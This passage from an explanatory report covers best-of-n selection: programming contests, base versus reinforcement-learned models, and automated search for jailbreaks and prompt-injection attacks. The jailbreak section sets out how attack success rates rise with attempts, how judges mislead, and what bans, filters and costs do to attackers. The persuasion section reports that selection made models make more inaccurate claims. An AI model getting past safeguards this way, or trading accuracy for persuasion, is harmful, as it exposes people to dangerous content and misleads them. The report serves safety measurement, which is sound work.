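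The largest model solved 21.0% of the development problems when its ten submissions were chosen from 1,000 programs, 31.8% when they were chosen from 100,000, and 34.2% when they were chosen from a million. When Li and colleagues removed the ten-submission limit in the Codeforces contests, the average ranking improved from the top 54.3% to the top 48.8%, so the system had left some correct programs unsubmitted under the limit.

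AlphaCode learned from contestants and performed about as well as the typical contestant. Selection greatly improved on its single attempts, which must have been far below that level, because 99% of its programs failed even the printed examples, which contestants can run before submitting. As in the robot experiments, selection mostly recovered skill that the model had lost in copying. A successor, AlphaCode 2, also generated up to a million programs per problem and did better than 85% of participants.

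OpenAI's systems had much more reinforcement learning, so they don't test the amplification argument directly, but they show how much selection can miss. At the IOI, each problem has subtasks worth separate points, and contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem and keep their best score on each subtask. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that o1-ioi scored 213 out of 600 in 2024. Submitting 50 of its programs chosen at random for each problem would have scored 156 on average, and submitting all 10,000 would have scored 362, just above the gold medal threshold. Selection therefore gained a little over a quarter of the points available beyond random choice, even though OpenAI had tuned it on earlier olympiads.

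The newer o3 scored 396 on the same problems with 50 submissions and a much cruder rule for choosing them. It had learned during training to check its own work, so some of the selection now happened within each attempt. For example, it would write a slow but simple program and compare the outputs of the two programs before submitting the fast one.

Codeforces ratings allow a rough comparison of the gains from selection and from further reinforcement learning. Without selection, o1-ioi had a rating of 1807. Discarding programs that failed the public tests raised it to 2092, and the full selection method raised it to 2214, better than 98% of competitors. With more reinforcement learning, o3 reached 2724 without a hand-built selection method.

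Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, describe selection at IOI 2025 in more detail. They used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and that was also trained with reinforcement learning. It wrote 5,000 programs per subtask, which the researchers grouped by their outputs. The model then compared a representative program from each group with those from other groups in ten matches, choosing the better program each time. Submitting programs from the groups with the most wins scored 447 points, enough for a gold medal, while random picks scored 300.

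Choosing the programs with the longest reasoning scored only 277, worse than random, so the rule OpenAI used for o3 doesn't work for every model. The same rule did help when used only to pick each group's representative. Picking representatives at random instead lowered the score from 447 to 406. With 50 programs per subtask instead of 5,000, the full method scored 332. The gap between the full method's score and the score without a submission limit widened as the number of programs grew, as it did in mathematics.

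In all of these contests, the official grader also acts as a verifier, so a system with 50 submissions only has to rank its best program among its top 50. Choosing a single program to use in a real product is harder.

OpenAI used a simpler selection method at IOI 2025, where it placed sixth overall, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score* (2025). At the ICPC a month later, its first submission was correct for 11 of the 12 problems and the hardest took nine submissions, according to an OpenAI team member quoted by Willison (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* reports that Google's Gemini solved 10, including one that no human team solved. Even when OpenAI's first submission was correct, the system may have written many programs before choosing which to submit.

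The older figures in this section are a poor guide to what models can do as of late 2026. HumanEval and MBPP, the exercises that Stroebl and colleagues used, were already too easy by 2025 to separate the best models. The strongest models now solve nearly all GSM8K and MATH problems at the first attempt, and in a single run they often complete programming work that would take an expert a day or longer. Repeated attempts still help on harder problems, but the scores of 15.9% on one attempt and 56% on 250 attempts are not upper limits.

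### Base models against reinforcement-learned models

A base model with enough attempts might match an RL-trained one if selection can find the good attempts. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the coverage of models before and after RL with verifiable rewards. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama base model with 8 billion.

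The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, in some cases by nearly 30 percentage points. The base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its RL-trained version when both had 128 attempts.

The same pattern appeared during training. In one run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while coverage with 256 attempts fell. RL made the model more reliable on many problems it could already solve sometimes, but also increased the number of problems the model never solved. This is partly because RL makes a model's attempts less varied. When Yue and colleagues sampled from the RL-trained model at a higher temperature to restore the lost randomness, its coverage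 improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

For each of six RL algorithms, they also subtracted the trained model's accuracy on one attempt from the base model's coverage with 256 attempts. The difference was always more than 40 points, so an imitator with 256 attempts and an exact checker did far better than an RL-trained model with one attempt. This strongly supports the amplification argument, but the comparison is uneven because the base model needs the answer key for every new problem, while the RL-trained model needs it only during training. Without a key, the base model would have to rely on voting or a learned judge, and would lose much of its advantage.

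Yue and colleagues go further and conclude that the solutions an RL-trained model finds are already present in the base model. Their most direct evidence is weak. On two problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model predicted the tokens of the RL-trained model's solutions about as well as those of its own most typical solutions. This shows that the solutions were not unusual for the base model, but not how often it would produce a correct one by itself.

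The result also held for programming and for questions about images, but those comparisons started from models that already had some training beyond imitation. Only the mathematics results are therefore about base models.

### Lucky guesses

When coverage is measured on mathematics problems, an attempt usually counts as correct if its final answer matches the key, so a model with enough attempts can guess the right answer. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would "solve" almost none of the problems with one attempt at each, but 64% of them within 1,024 attempts.

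Guessing could also make base models look better than RL-trained ones. A base model's guesses are more varied, so over many attempts one is more likely to be right by accident. Lucky guesses may explain why Pythia-160M, a tiny model, reached 57% coverage on MATH but solved no contest programming problems, where a guess almost never passes the tests. The difference might also come from its lack of training on code.

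Researchers have read models' solutions to find out how common lucky guesses are. Yue and colleagues checked GSM8K problems that the models had solved, but in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME problems, the figures were 5 of 6 for the base model (leaving out one unclear case) and 4 of 6 for the RL-trained model. Brown and colleagues read 105 Llama solutions to GSM8K problems and found sound reasoning in over 90%. They also found that the only problem the larger Llama model never got "correct" in 10,000 attempts had a wrong answer in the key.

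The geometry study came to a very different result. Yue and Qu had GPT-5.4 check one solution with the correct answer for each of 195 problems, without indicating which answers were correct. It accepted only 12 of the solutions as following from the given facts and rejected 181. Human reviewers agreed with all 20 verdicts they checked. The problems probably explain part of the difference, since a geometry solution can go wrong at one step and still arrive at a plausible angle or length. The test was also stricter because it covered only one solution per problem, while Yue and colleagues needed only one sound solution among all those with the right answer.

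These checks suggest that lucky guesses don't explain all of the base models' advantage, at least in the mathematics that Yue and colleagues tested. But the checks cover few problems, and none shows how much of the lead at large n would remain if only sound solutions counted. Wang and colleagues found that faulty solutions inflate coverage more than they inflate other measures, which is a reason to expect the lead to shrink. In formal proofs, Lean checks every step, so faulty solutions don't count, and coverage still rose with more attempts.

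### When training shrinks or widens coverage

RL doesn't have to reduce coverage. In theory, it can raise the success rate on any problem that the model sometimes solves. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* gives the formula for an idealised case in which RL optimises the exact expected reward while a penalty keeps the model near its starting point. A success rate of p becomes

p·e^β / (p·e^β + 1 − p),

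where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. With β = 5, a success rate of 1% becomes 60%.

In practice, training uses only a few attempts per problem. If the model makes eight attempts at a problem it solves 1% of the time, all eight fail 92% of the time, and the model then learns almost nothing from that problem. Meanwhile, training on easier problems makes the model more certain of its usual approach in general, so the rare correct solution may become much rarer before training rewards it.

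This account predicts losses mainly on problems that the base model solves between about 0.2% and 10% of the time, because easier problems get plenty of rewarded attempts and harder ones have little coverage to lose. The predicted losses appeared in experiments with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which also tested a remedy. The remedy first samples eight attempts at each problem from the base model. If at least one is correct, training proceeds as usual. If none is, training instead penalises the model for moving away from the base model on that problem. Over three runs, this gave higher single-attempt accuracy and higher coverage at large n than standard training.

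The remedy protects solutions that the base model already finds occasionally, but it doesn't add new ones. Researchers still dispute whether RL can. Yue and colleagues found that increasing the number of attempts per problem during training from 8 to 32 raised coverage only slightly, but left open whether a model trained for much longer would overtake the base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argues that RL can add solutions if the problems come in a suitable order.

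OpenAI's olympiad results are some evidence for the effect of longer training. With 50 submissions per problem, o3 scored higher than o1-ioi would have scored with 10,000. If additional RL had only made o1-ioi's existing solutions more reliable, o3 should have had trouble beating that score. But o3 also had newer training data, and *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* doesn't compare either system with its base model, so RL may not account for all of the improvement.

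Part of this dispute is about what counts as a new solution. Strictly, no training can add a solution, because a language model can already produce any text. But suppose RL raises a model's success rate from one in a billion attempts to one in a hundred, by training it on easier problems that teach it parts of the method. Someone limited to 1,000 attempts would call that a new ability. Yue and colleagues therefore limit their comparison to numbers of attempts that are practical to run.

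More imitation can also widen coverage. In *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, Levi (2026) analyses a simple statistical model, not a language model, in which the share of failures after k attempts falls as k^(−b). With more training data, b rises until it reaches a limit set by how many problems are very hard. A hundredfold increase in attempts cuts failures by a factor of 10 when b = 0.5 and by a factor of 100 when b = 1. Levi advises putting resources into training until b stops rising, and then into more attempts. An experiment in which a small model learned mathematics from a larger one showed similar behaviour.

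### Copying experts or learning from a verifier

A developer can improve a model by training it to copy expert solutions, or by letting it make its own attempts and telling it which are correct. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) prove that the second method can be much better. In their setup, both methods start from the same base model. The first gets n correct expert solutions, and the second gets n verdicts on the model's own attempts. The model can write at most H tokens per problem, and it scores higher the sooner it reaches the correct answer.

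In the worst case, copying falls short of the best achievable score by at least an amount proportional to H/√n, while a simple method that uses the verifier falls short by at most an amount proportional to H/n. Quadrupling the data n halves the first bound and cuts the second to a quarter. If n grows in proportion to the attempt length H, the first bound grows as √H and the second stays about the same, so the verifier's advantage increases with longer attempts.

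Correct solutions to the same problem can be very different. One expert goes straight to the answer, while another tries three approaches and backtracks twice. A model that copies them has to learn this whole mixture, including the detours, with no signal about which solutions were more efficient. A verifier supplies that signal. Variety then helps, because some of the model's own attempts will be better than its average and training can favour them.

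The proof requires that the base model's attempts vary in quality and that the model have a reasonable chance of doing somewhat better than its own average. These conditions are close to the first two premises of the amplification argument. Setlur and colleagues found that common pre-trained models met both. In their experiments with Llama models, copying did worse when the base model's solutions were more varied. Best-of-n search also beat S1, a model trained to copy long written reasoning, at the same token budgets.

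The theorem shows that copying does badly for some base models, and it covers only experts whose solutions are fairly similar to what the base model already writes. It doesn't imply that a verifier is always better than an expert, particularly a much stronger one. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned by copying the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a far more capable model. Its coverage was well above the base model's at every number of attempts, which RL on the same base model had not achieved. Although the Qwen model learned only by imitation, DeepSeek-R1 had gained much of its skill through RL with a verifier.

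## Automated search for prompts that break a model's safeguards

Developers train most public models to refuse harmful requests, and many add filters that block dangerous answers. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past these safeguards. To search for jailbreaks automatically, testers have one model write many requests, send them to the model under test, and use a judge to mark which answers are harmful. The attack success rate after n attempts is the share of harmful test requests for which at least one attempt succeeds. This is the same quantity as coverage, but here a success means that the safeguards failed.

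Nearly all the models in these tests, including the ones that wrote the requests, were trained further after imitation, so the results are only indirect evidence about imitated skill. The refusals also come from that further training. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) tested a base model, and a typical attempt succeeded about half the time by the judge's count.

### Success as a function of n

If each attempt to break a model's safeguards has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, then 10,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. For a second model, where each attempt has a 1 in a million chance, the same number of attempts has a 1% chance. A tester who makes only 100 attempts on each model will almost certainly see no success on either, even though each attempt is 100 times as likely to succeed on the first.

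According to Schaeffer and colleagues, work in 2024 found that repeatedly varying requests at random raised attack success rates along an approximate power law, and a mix of easy and hard requests can explain this pattern. Biroli disputes that the power law is clean, because the exponent kept changing as the number of attempts grew.

Developers have begun to publish such figures. VentureBeat reported some from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, on attacks that hide instructions in material an AI agent reads. When the agent operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% within 200 attempts. If every case had been equally easy, 20 attempts would have reached 98%, so some cases must have been much harder than others. With the extra safeguards, the success rate within 200 attempts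 was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, which is compatible with a success rate of 1 in 1,000.

### Forecasting failures that a test hasn't seen

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures in a large deployment from a much smaller test. They measured each request's elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This reveals more than checking whether a single answer is harmful, because two requests might both produce harmless answers on the first try even though one elicits the behaviour once in 100 attempts and the other once in a billion.

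A larger deployment contains more extreme requests. The most effective of 100,000 requests is typically somewhere in the top 0.001%, which a test of 1,000 requests doesn't reach. To estimate it, Jones and colleagues used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximum values such as record floods. They converted each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

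which rises with p. They assumed that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests scoring above ψ falls in a straight line as ψ rises. They fitted this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it. In terms of probabilities, the forecast for the most effective of n requests is

−log p_max ≈ A·n^(−c),

where the fitted line determines A and c.

For example, suppose the most effective of 100 requests works with probability 10^(−8), and the most effective of 1,000 with probability 10^(−6). The exponent has shrunk in magnitude by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and is forecast to shrink by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests. The most effective of 10,000 requests should then work with probability 10^(−4.5), and the most effective of 100,000 with probability 10^(−3.375), or about once in 2,400 attempts.

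The researchers tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to help without refusing wrote the requests, 100,000 about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Sampling enough answers to measure tiny probabilities would have taken a lot of compute, so in most experiments the researchers calculated the probability that a model would produce one fixed sentence containing harmful information. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecast with the actual value.

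Of the forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all test sizes. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. Since 72% of the forecasts missed by less than one order of magnitude, the rest must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

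Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The extreme-value method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. The extreme-value method therefore tends to overestimate the risk, and in another experiment in the paper, its overestimates grew the further ahead it forecast.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of n requests draws the harmful sentence if each is sent once:

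1 − (1−p₁)(1−p₂)…(1−pₙ).

They used 1,000 requests to forecast this for up to 500,000, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude. The aggregate risk can be high even if no single request works often.

Searching for a fixed sentence is a crude measure because it misses answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 requests and searched them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the best request would work more than half the time. But a keyword doesn't show that the instructions would work either. In all of these experiments, the test requests and the later ones came from the same source, whereas a real attacker can learn from failures and change tactics.

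*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) addresses bad forecasts differently, by training the model itself so that its performance on a few tasks accurately predicts its worst performance on many.

### Estimating rare failures with fewer samples

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed sentence with a judge's verdict on whole answers and uses importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. The samples come from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, and each harmful answer is weighted to correct for the alteration. If the original model produces answer x with probability p(x) and the copy produces it with probability q(x), a harmful answer counts as p(x)/q(x). For example, a harmful answer that is 5,000 times as likely to come from the copy counts as 1/5,000 of a harmful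 answer. The average over all samples estimates how often the original model would give a harmful answer.

This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. With 500 samples, it could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, while 500 ordinary samples would have only a 5% chance of containing a harmful answer. It requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated rare failures without that access, in ten open-weight and two frontier models. It measured extreme resource consumption, and the estimates varied substantially with the model and the source of the requests.

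Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, forecast the attack success rate itself. They made 100 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests and fitted a Beta distribution to the success rates, as in the earlier explanation of power laws. If S(n) is the measured success rate after n attempts, their forecast for a larger number N is

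1 − (1 − S(n))·(n/N)^α,

where α comes from the fitted distribution. If 60% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts and α = 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 84%.

Their forecasts for 1,000 attempts missed by 1.66 percentage points on average. A naive method that treated each request's measured success rate as exact missed by 12.04 points, because it assumes that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed. Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attack methods can change with n. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method succeeded less often than another with a single attempt but more often by 15 attempts.

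### A better attacker or more draws

A jailbreak that works once may fail the next time, because the model under test also behaves randomly, whereas a program that passes a good set of tests will probably keep working. Angell and colleagues show how much this randomness matters by sending 313 harmful requests to five models, repeating each request 10,000 times per model with the same wording. The table compares the answer each model gives when randomness is turned off with its 10,000 random answers.

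| Model | Harmful answer without randomness | At least one in 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The attacker here needs no skill, since a few lines of code can send the same message repeatedly. A rising attack success rate is therefore not evidence that selection has produced a better attacker.

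But some requests really are more likely than others to get a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues also tested ordinary paraphrases, not designed as attacks, and found that wording could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, paraphrasing raised the estimated chance from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A search over many requests can find and keep the most effective wording.

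An attack success rate can't distinguish between these two effects. Suppose every request an attacker's model writes works once in 10,000 attempts. Alternatively, suppose one request in 10,000 works every time and the others never do. In both cases, sending 10,000 different requests gives a 63% chance of success. In the first case, the successful request is no better than the rest and will almost certainly fail next time. In the second, the attacker has found a request that can be reused, and only this case resembles amplified skill. A tester can tell the cases apart by resending the successful request many times, which measures its elicitation probability.

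More draws can also make up for less skill. Jones and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku at writing requests. In one example, Sonnet's best request was more effective than Haiku's when both wrote the same number, and its lead grew as that number increased. But the same money bought ten times as many requests from Haiku, which gave a better result. Over 223 comparisons, the forecasts were right about the better use of the budget 63% of the time, only somewhat more often than always choosing the more frequent winner (54%). When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

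None of this compares the search with a typical human attacker. The nearest evidence is in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) from FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards. It reports that for some models, an expert could find about ten times as many reusable jailbreaks as FAR.AI's low-effort automated search, so expertise evidently still helps. The dangerous knowledge in a successful answer comes from the model under attack, so even a very good jailbreak amplifies only the attacker's skill at getting past safeguards.

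### Answers that only look harmful

False positives can also inflate the attack success rate. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, then 10,000 attempts per request will make 63% of requests look broken, even for a model that never gives a harmful answer. Missed successes distort the result less when n is large. A judge that catches only 6% of harmful answers makes an attack appear to need about 17 times as many attempts, but the measured success rate still rises with n.

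This matters for the table above, because an automated judge scored the answers. If its false positive rate was the same for all five models, Olmo's result limits that rate to about 1 in 50,000, and false positives could account for at most 18 of Llama-3.1-8B's 74 percentage points. But judges' error rates depend on the model whose answers they score, so false positives could account for more than that.

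*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared automated judges' verdicts with human ones on 596 answers. A classifier built for the task caught 97% of the harmful answers, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was harmless. Three general chat models wrongly flagged few answers but caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful ones. Two laboratories using different judges could therefore report very different success rates for the same attack on the same model.

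*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked four judges against 6,642 human labels and found that they classified answers as harmful or harmless correctly only slightly more often than chance. Another judge had already flagged all of these answers as harmful, so they were harder to classify than a random set. But an attack that draws thousands of answers and keeps whatever the judge flags selects for the same kind of answer. In one comparison, repeated sampling had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest once the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of positive verdicts that were correct.

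The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. If 20% of flagged answers are actually harmful and the errors are independent, ten of them have an 89% chance of including at least one harmful answer. But if the model never gives a harmful answer to a request, all ten are false positives.

Using several judges is a less certain remedy. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found kinds of request on which judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. In Biroli's human audit, only 14% of the answers one judge flagged were harmful, compared with 79% of those a second judge flagged and 88% of those both flagged. Agreement helped here, but most of the gain came from the better judge.

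Even the human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* record only whether the model complied, not whether its instructions would work. An attacker who needs a model's help to make a dangerous substance probably can't tell a correct recipe from a plausible wrong one either, and testing it may be expensive or fatal. For such requests the attacker lacks anything close to an exact checker, so selection is weaker.

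### What limits the number of attempts

For an attacker, n is the number of attempts they can make before giving up or getting caught. A service can limit n by capping attempts per account. If the cap is 100 and each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the attacker has about a 1% chance of succeeding with each account.

Bans have a similar effect. If an attempt succeeds with probability p and otherwise triggers a ban with a small probability b, the chance of succeeding before a ban is about p/(p+b). With p at 1 in 10,000 and b at 1 in 100, that is again about 1%. An attacker with 100 accounts is back to a 63% chance, so bans are only as effective as the checks that stop people from opening new accounts. Still, *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out commercial models partly because harmful queries often led to account suspensions, which made large tests impractical.

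Filters instead lower the chance that each attempt succeeds. If a model's own training stops 99% of attempts and a separate filter catches 99% of the rest, only 1 in 10,000 gets through. This figure assumes the two layers fail independently, but an attack that gets past one may also be more likely to get past the other.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first version of these filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. If every attempt had a 4.4% chance, an attacker would have even odds of success after about 16 attempts. The newer version runs a low-compute check on every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, which reads the request and the answer together. Reading them together reduced serious vulnerabilities per attempt by a factor of 2.2, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026).

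In 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours, testers found one serious vulnerability in the new system. At that rate, 10,000 attempts would have about a 5% chance of finding one. This estimate is uncertain because a single success is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 36,000 to 1 in 8 million. The attempts also weren't independent, because human testers learn as they go. The system adds about 1% to computing costs and refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of use.

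Getting past a filter can also make a model's answers less accurate. Anthropic found that some jailbreaks reduced a model's score on the GPQA science questions from 74% to as low as 32%. An attacker may therefore need several successful jailbreaks to get one correct answer, and some way to recognise it.

The average cost of a successful attack combines these effects. At one cent per attempt, a success chance of 1 in 10,000 means an average cost of $100, and 1 in a million means $10,000. In July 2026, FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak with its automated search. It defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and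 FAR.AI estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. The search recombined known techniques, so an attack using a new technique might cost less.

Government testers measure effort in experts' time. By its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. For biological misuse, however, its experts needed 40 times as long with one model as with another released six months earlier. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in two later models, which is consistent with AISI's results because a fixed automated search is a weaker test than a determined expert.

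These differences limit how much one company's defences can achieve, since an attacker can switch to the least protected model that is capable enough. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on jailbreak testing, the speaker said that some providers' latest models took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours, and attributed improvements mainly to effort and investment. The speaker saw much less progress for models whose weights attackers can modify. Anyone running such a model on their own hardware faces no bans or limits on attempts, and can remove the safeguards entirely.

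## Trials with people: persuasion and phishing messages

The most reliable way to find out whether a message persuades someone is to send it and see what they do, so human response is the natural verifier for persuasion. Because comparing many versions this way is slow and expensive, most trials with people test only one at a time.

### Choosing replies in political conversations

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest test of selection on human audiences. Its three experiments involved nearly 77,000 UK adults, most of whom discussed a political issue with a language model that tried to change their minds. They rated their agreement with a set of statements on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference in final opinion between people who had this conversation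 and a control group who did not.

The researchers built a verifier by training GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a person would change their mind, given the conversation so far. In the second experiment, the model under test wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and the person saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. The third experiment used 20 candidates.

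This is step-level selection, which can produce a series of replies that the model would otherwise be very unlikely to write. The conversations lasted seven turns on average. Given the person's messages, choosing among 12 replies at each of seven turns can make a particular series of replies up to 12^7, or about 36 million, times as likely. The table shows how much selection changed the persuasive effect.

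| Models | Change from selection (points) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 with 8 and 405 billion parameters | +2.32 |
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 (second experiment) | −0.08 |
| Two versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 (third experiment) | +0.80 |
| Frontier models, both experiments combined | +0.63 |

The smaller Llama model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model.

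The Llama results come close to a direct test of the amplification argument. Both Llama models were base models that the researchers had trained to hold conversations by imitating 100,000 example dialogues. The test is imperfect because ChatGPT wrote those dialogues, so some of the imitated skill came from a model with further training.

The researchers also tried selecting before imitation, by training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues from the first experiment. This raised the persuasive effect by only 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. One possible reason is that a single conversation is weak evidence of how good its replies were. Someone may move 30 points because they had never thought about the issue before, so the most successful dialogues may mostly be those with people who were easy to persuade. A reward model trained on tens of thousands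 of conversations can average out such differences, and it compares replies to the same person.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that selection helped frontier models less because further training makes these models' replies more consistent, which leaves the reward model less variety to choose from. This fits the evidence that reinforcement learning reduces the variety of a model's attempts. The judge's ability relative to the model it judges may also matter, as it did in Song and colleagues' mathematics tests. The reward model was a version of GPT-4o, so it was far more capable than the small Llama model but not clearly more capable than the frontier models.

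Selection could probably gain more than 2.32 points. All the candidates at a given turn came from the same prompt, with the same persuasion strategy, and the researchers expect that choosing across strategies would work better. Changing the strategy alone gained about as much as choosing among a dozen replies at every turn. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 2.29 points more persuasive, averaged over the experiments, than simply telling it to be persuasive.

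### What selection did to accuracy

Selection made the Llama models less accurate. The share of their factual claims that an automated fact-checker rated as accurate fell by 2.22 percentage points. Imitating persuasive dialogues raised that share by 4.89 points but did not make the models noticeably more persuasive.

This is a typical result of selecting by an incomplete score. The reward model learned only from changes of opinion, so its training penalised a false claim only if the claim made the message less persuasive. People seem to be bad at noticing false claims. In a later study by the same group, the share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

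However, false claims don't seem to make models more persuasive. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Persuasive conversations tended to contain more factual claims, true or false, and conditions that increased the number of claims often made them less accurate. In the most persuasive conditions, models made about 22 claims per conversation and 30% were inaccurate, compared with about 6 claims and 16% on average.

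The number of claims probably explains only part of the gain from selection. The reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation, and across prompts each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 more points of persuasion. At that rate, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32-point gain. The rest may come from better claims or from other qualities, such as tone.

### AI against expert persuaders

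The 2025 experiments had no human persuaders, so they can't show whether selection made a model more persuasive than the people it imitated. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of people, including professional canvassers and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters, four of whom were world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

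| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Members of the public selected by a tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems were versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, all trained well beyond imitation, and Hackenburg and colleagues do not describe any selection among candidate replies. The AI's lead is therefore not evidence for best-of-n sampling. It came mainly from the speed and length of the AI's replies, which averaged 294 words and took under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds.

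To test this explanation, the researchers had the AI write replies about as long as the debaters' and at about the same speed. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6), and it made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across the human and AI conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

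The restriction changed both length and speed, so it can't separate their effects. The link with the number of claims is also only a correlation. But the result is hard to explain if the AI's lead came from better arguments of the same length. Under equal conditions, a single attempt by these models was about as persuasive as one by a coached expert.

In a rough comparison of the two studies, the small Llama model without selection moved people about 6 points, not far from the 4.7 points of a random member of the public. With selection, it moved them about 9 points, close to the elite debaters' 8.3. This looks like the step from ordinary to expert skill that the amplification argument predicts, but the match with the debaters may be a coincidence, because the studies used different issues and control groups and the Llama model could write faster than a person.

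The 2026 study also selected its human persuaders. Before the main experiment, 1,154 members of the public competed in a four-round tournament, averaging about eight conversations each, and the researchers invited back roughly the best tenth. This group was 2.5 points more persuasive than random members of the public. Selection probably caused only part of the difference, because the winners also had three hours of practice and much larger bonuses. Persuaders within the same group differed little in ability, with a pooled standard deviation of about 0.7 points. If the public varies by the same amount, even a perfect choice of the best tenth would gain only about 1.2 points.

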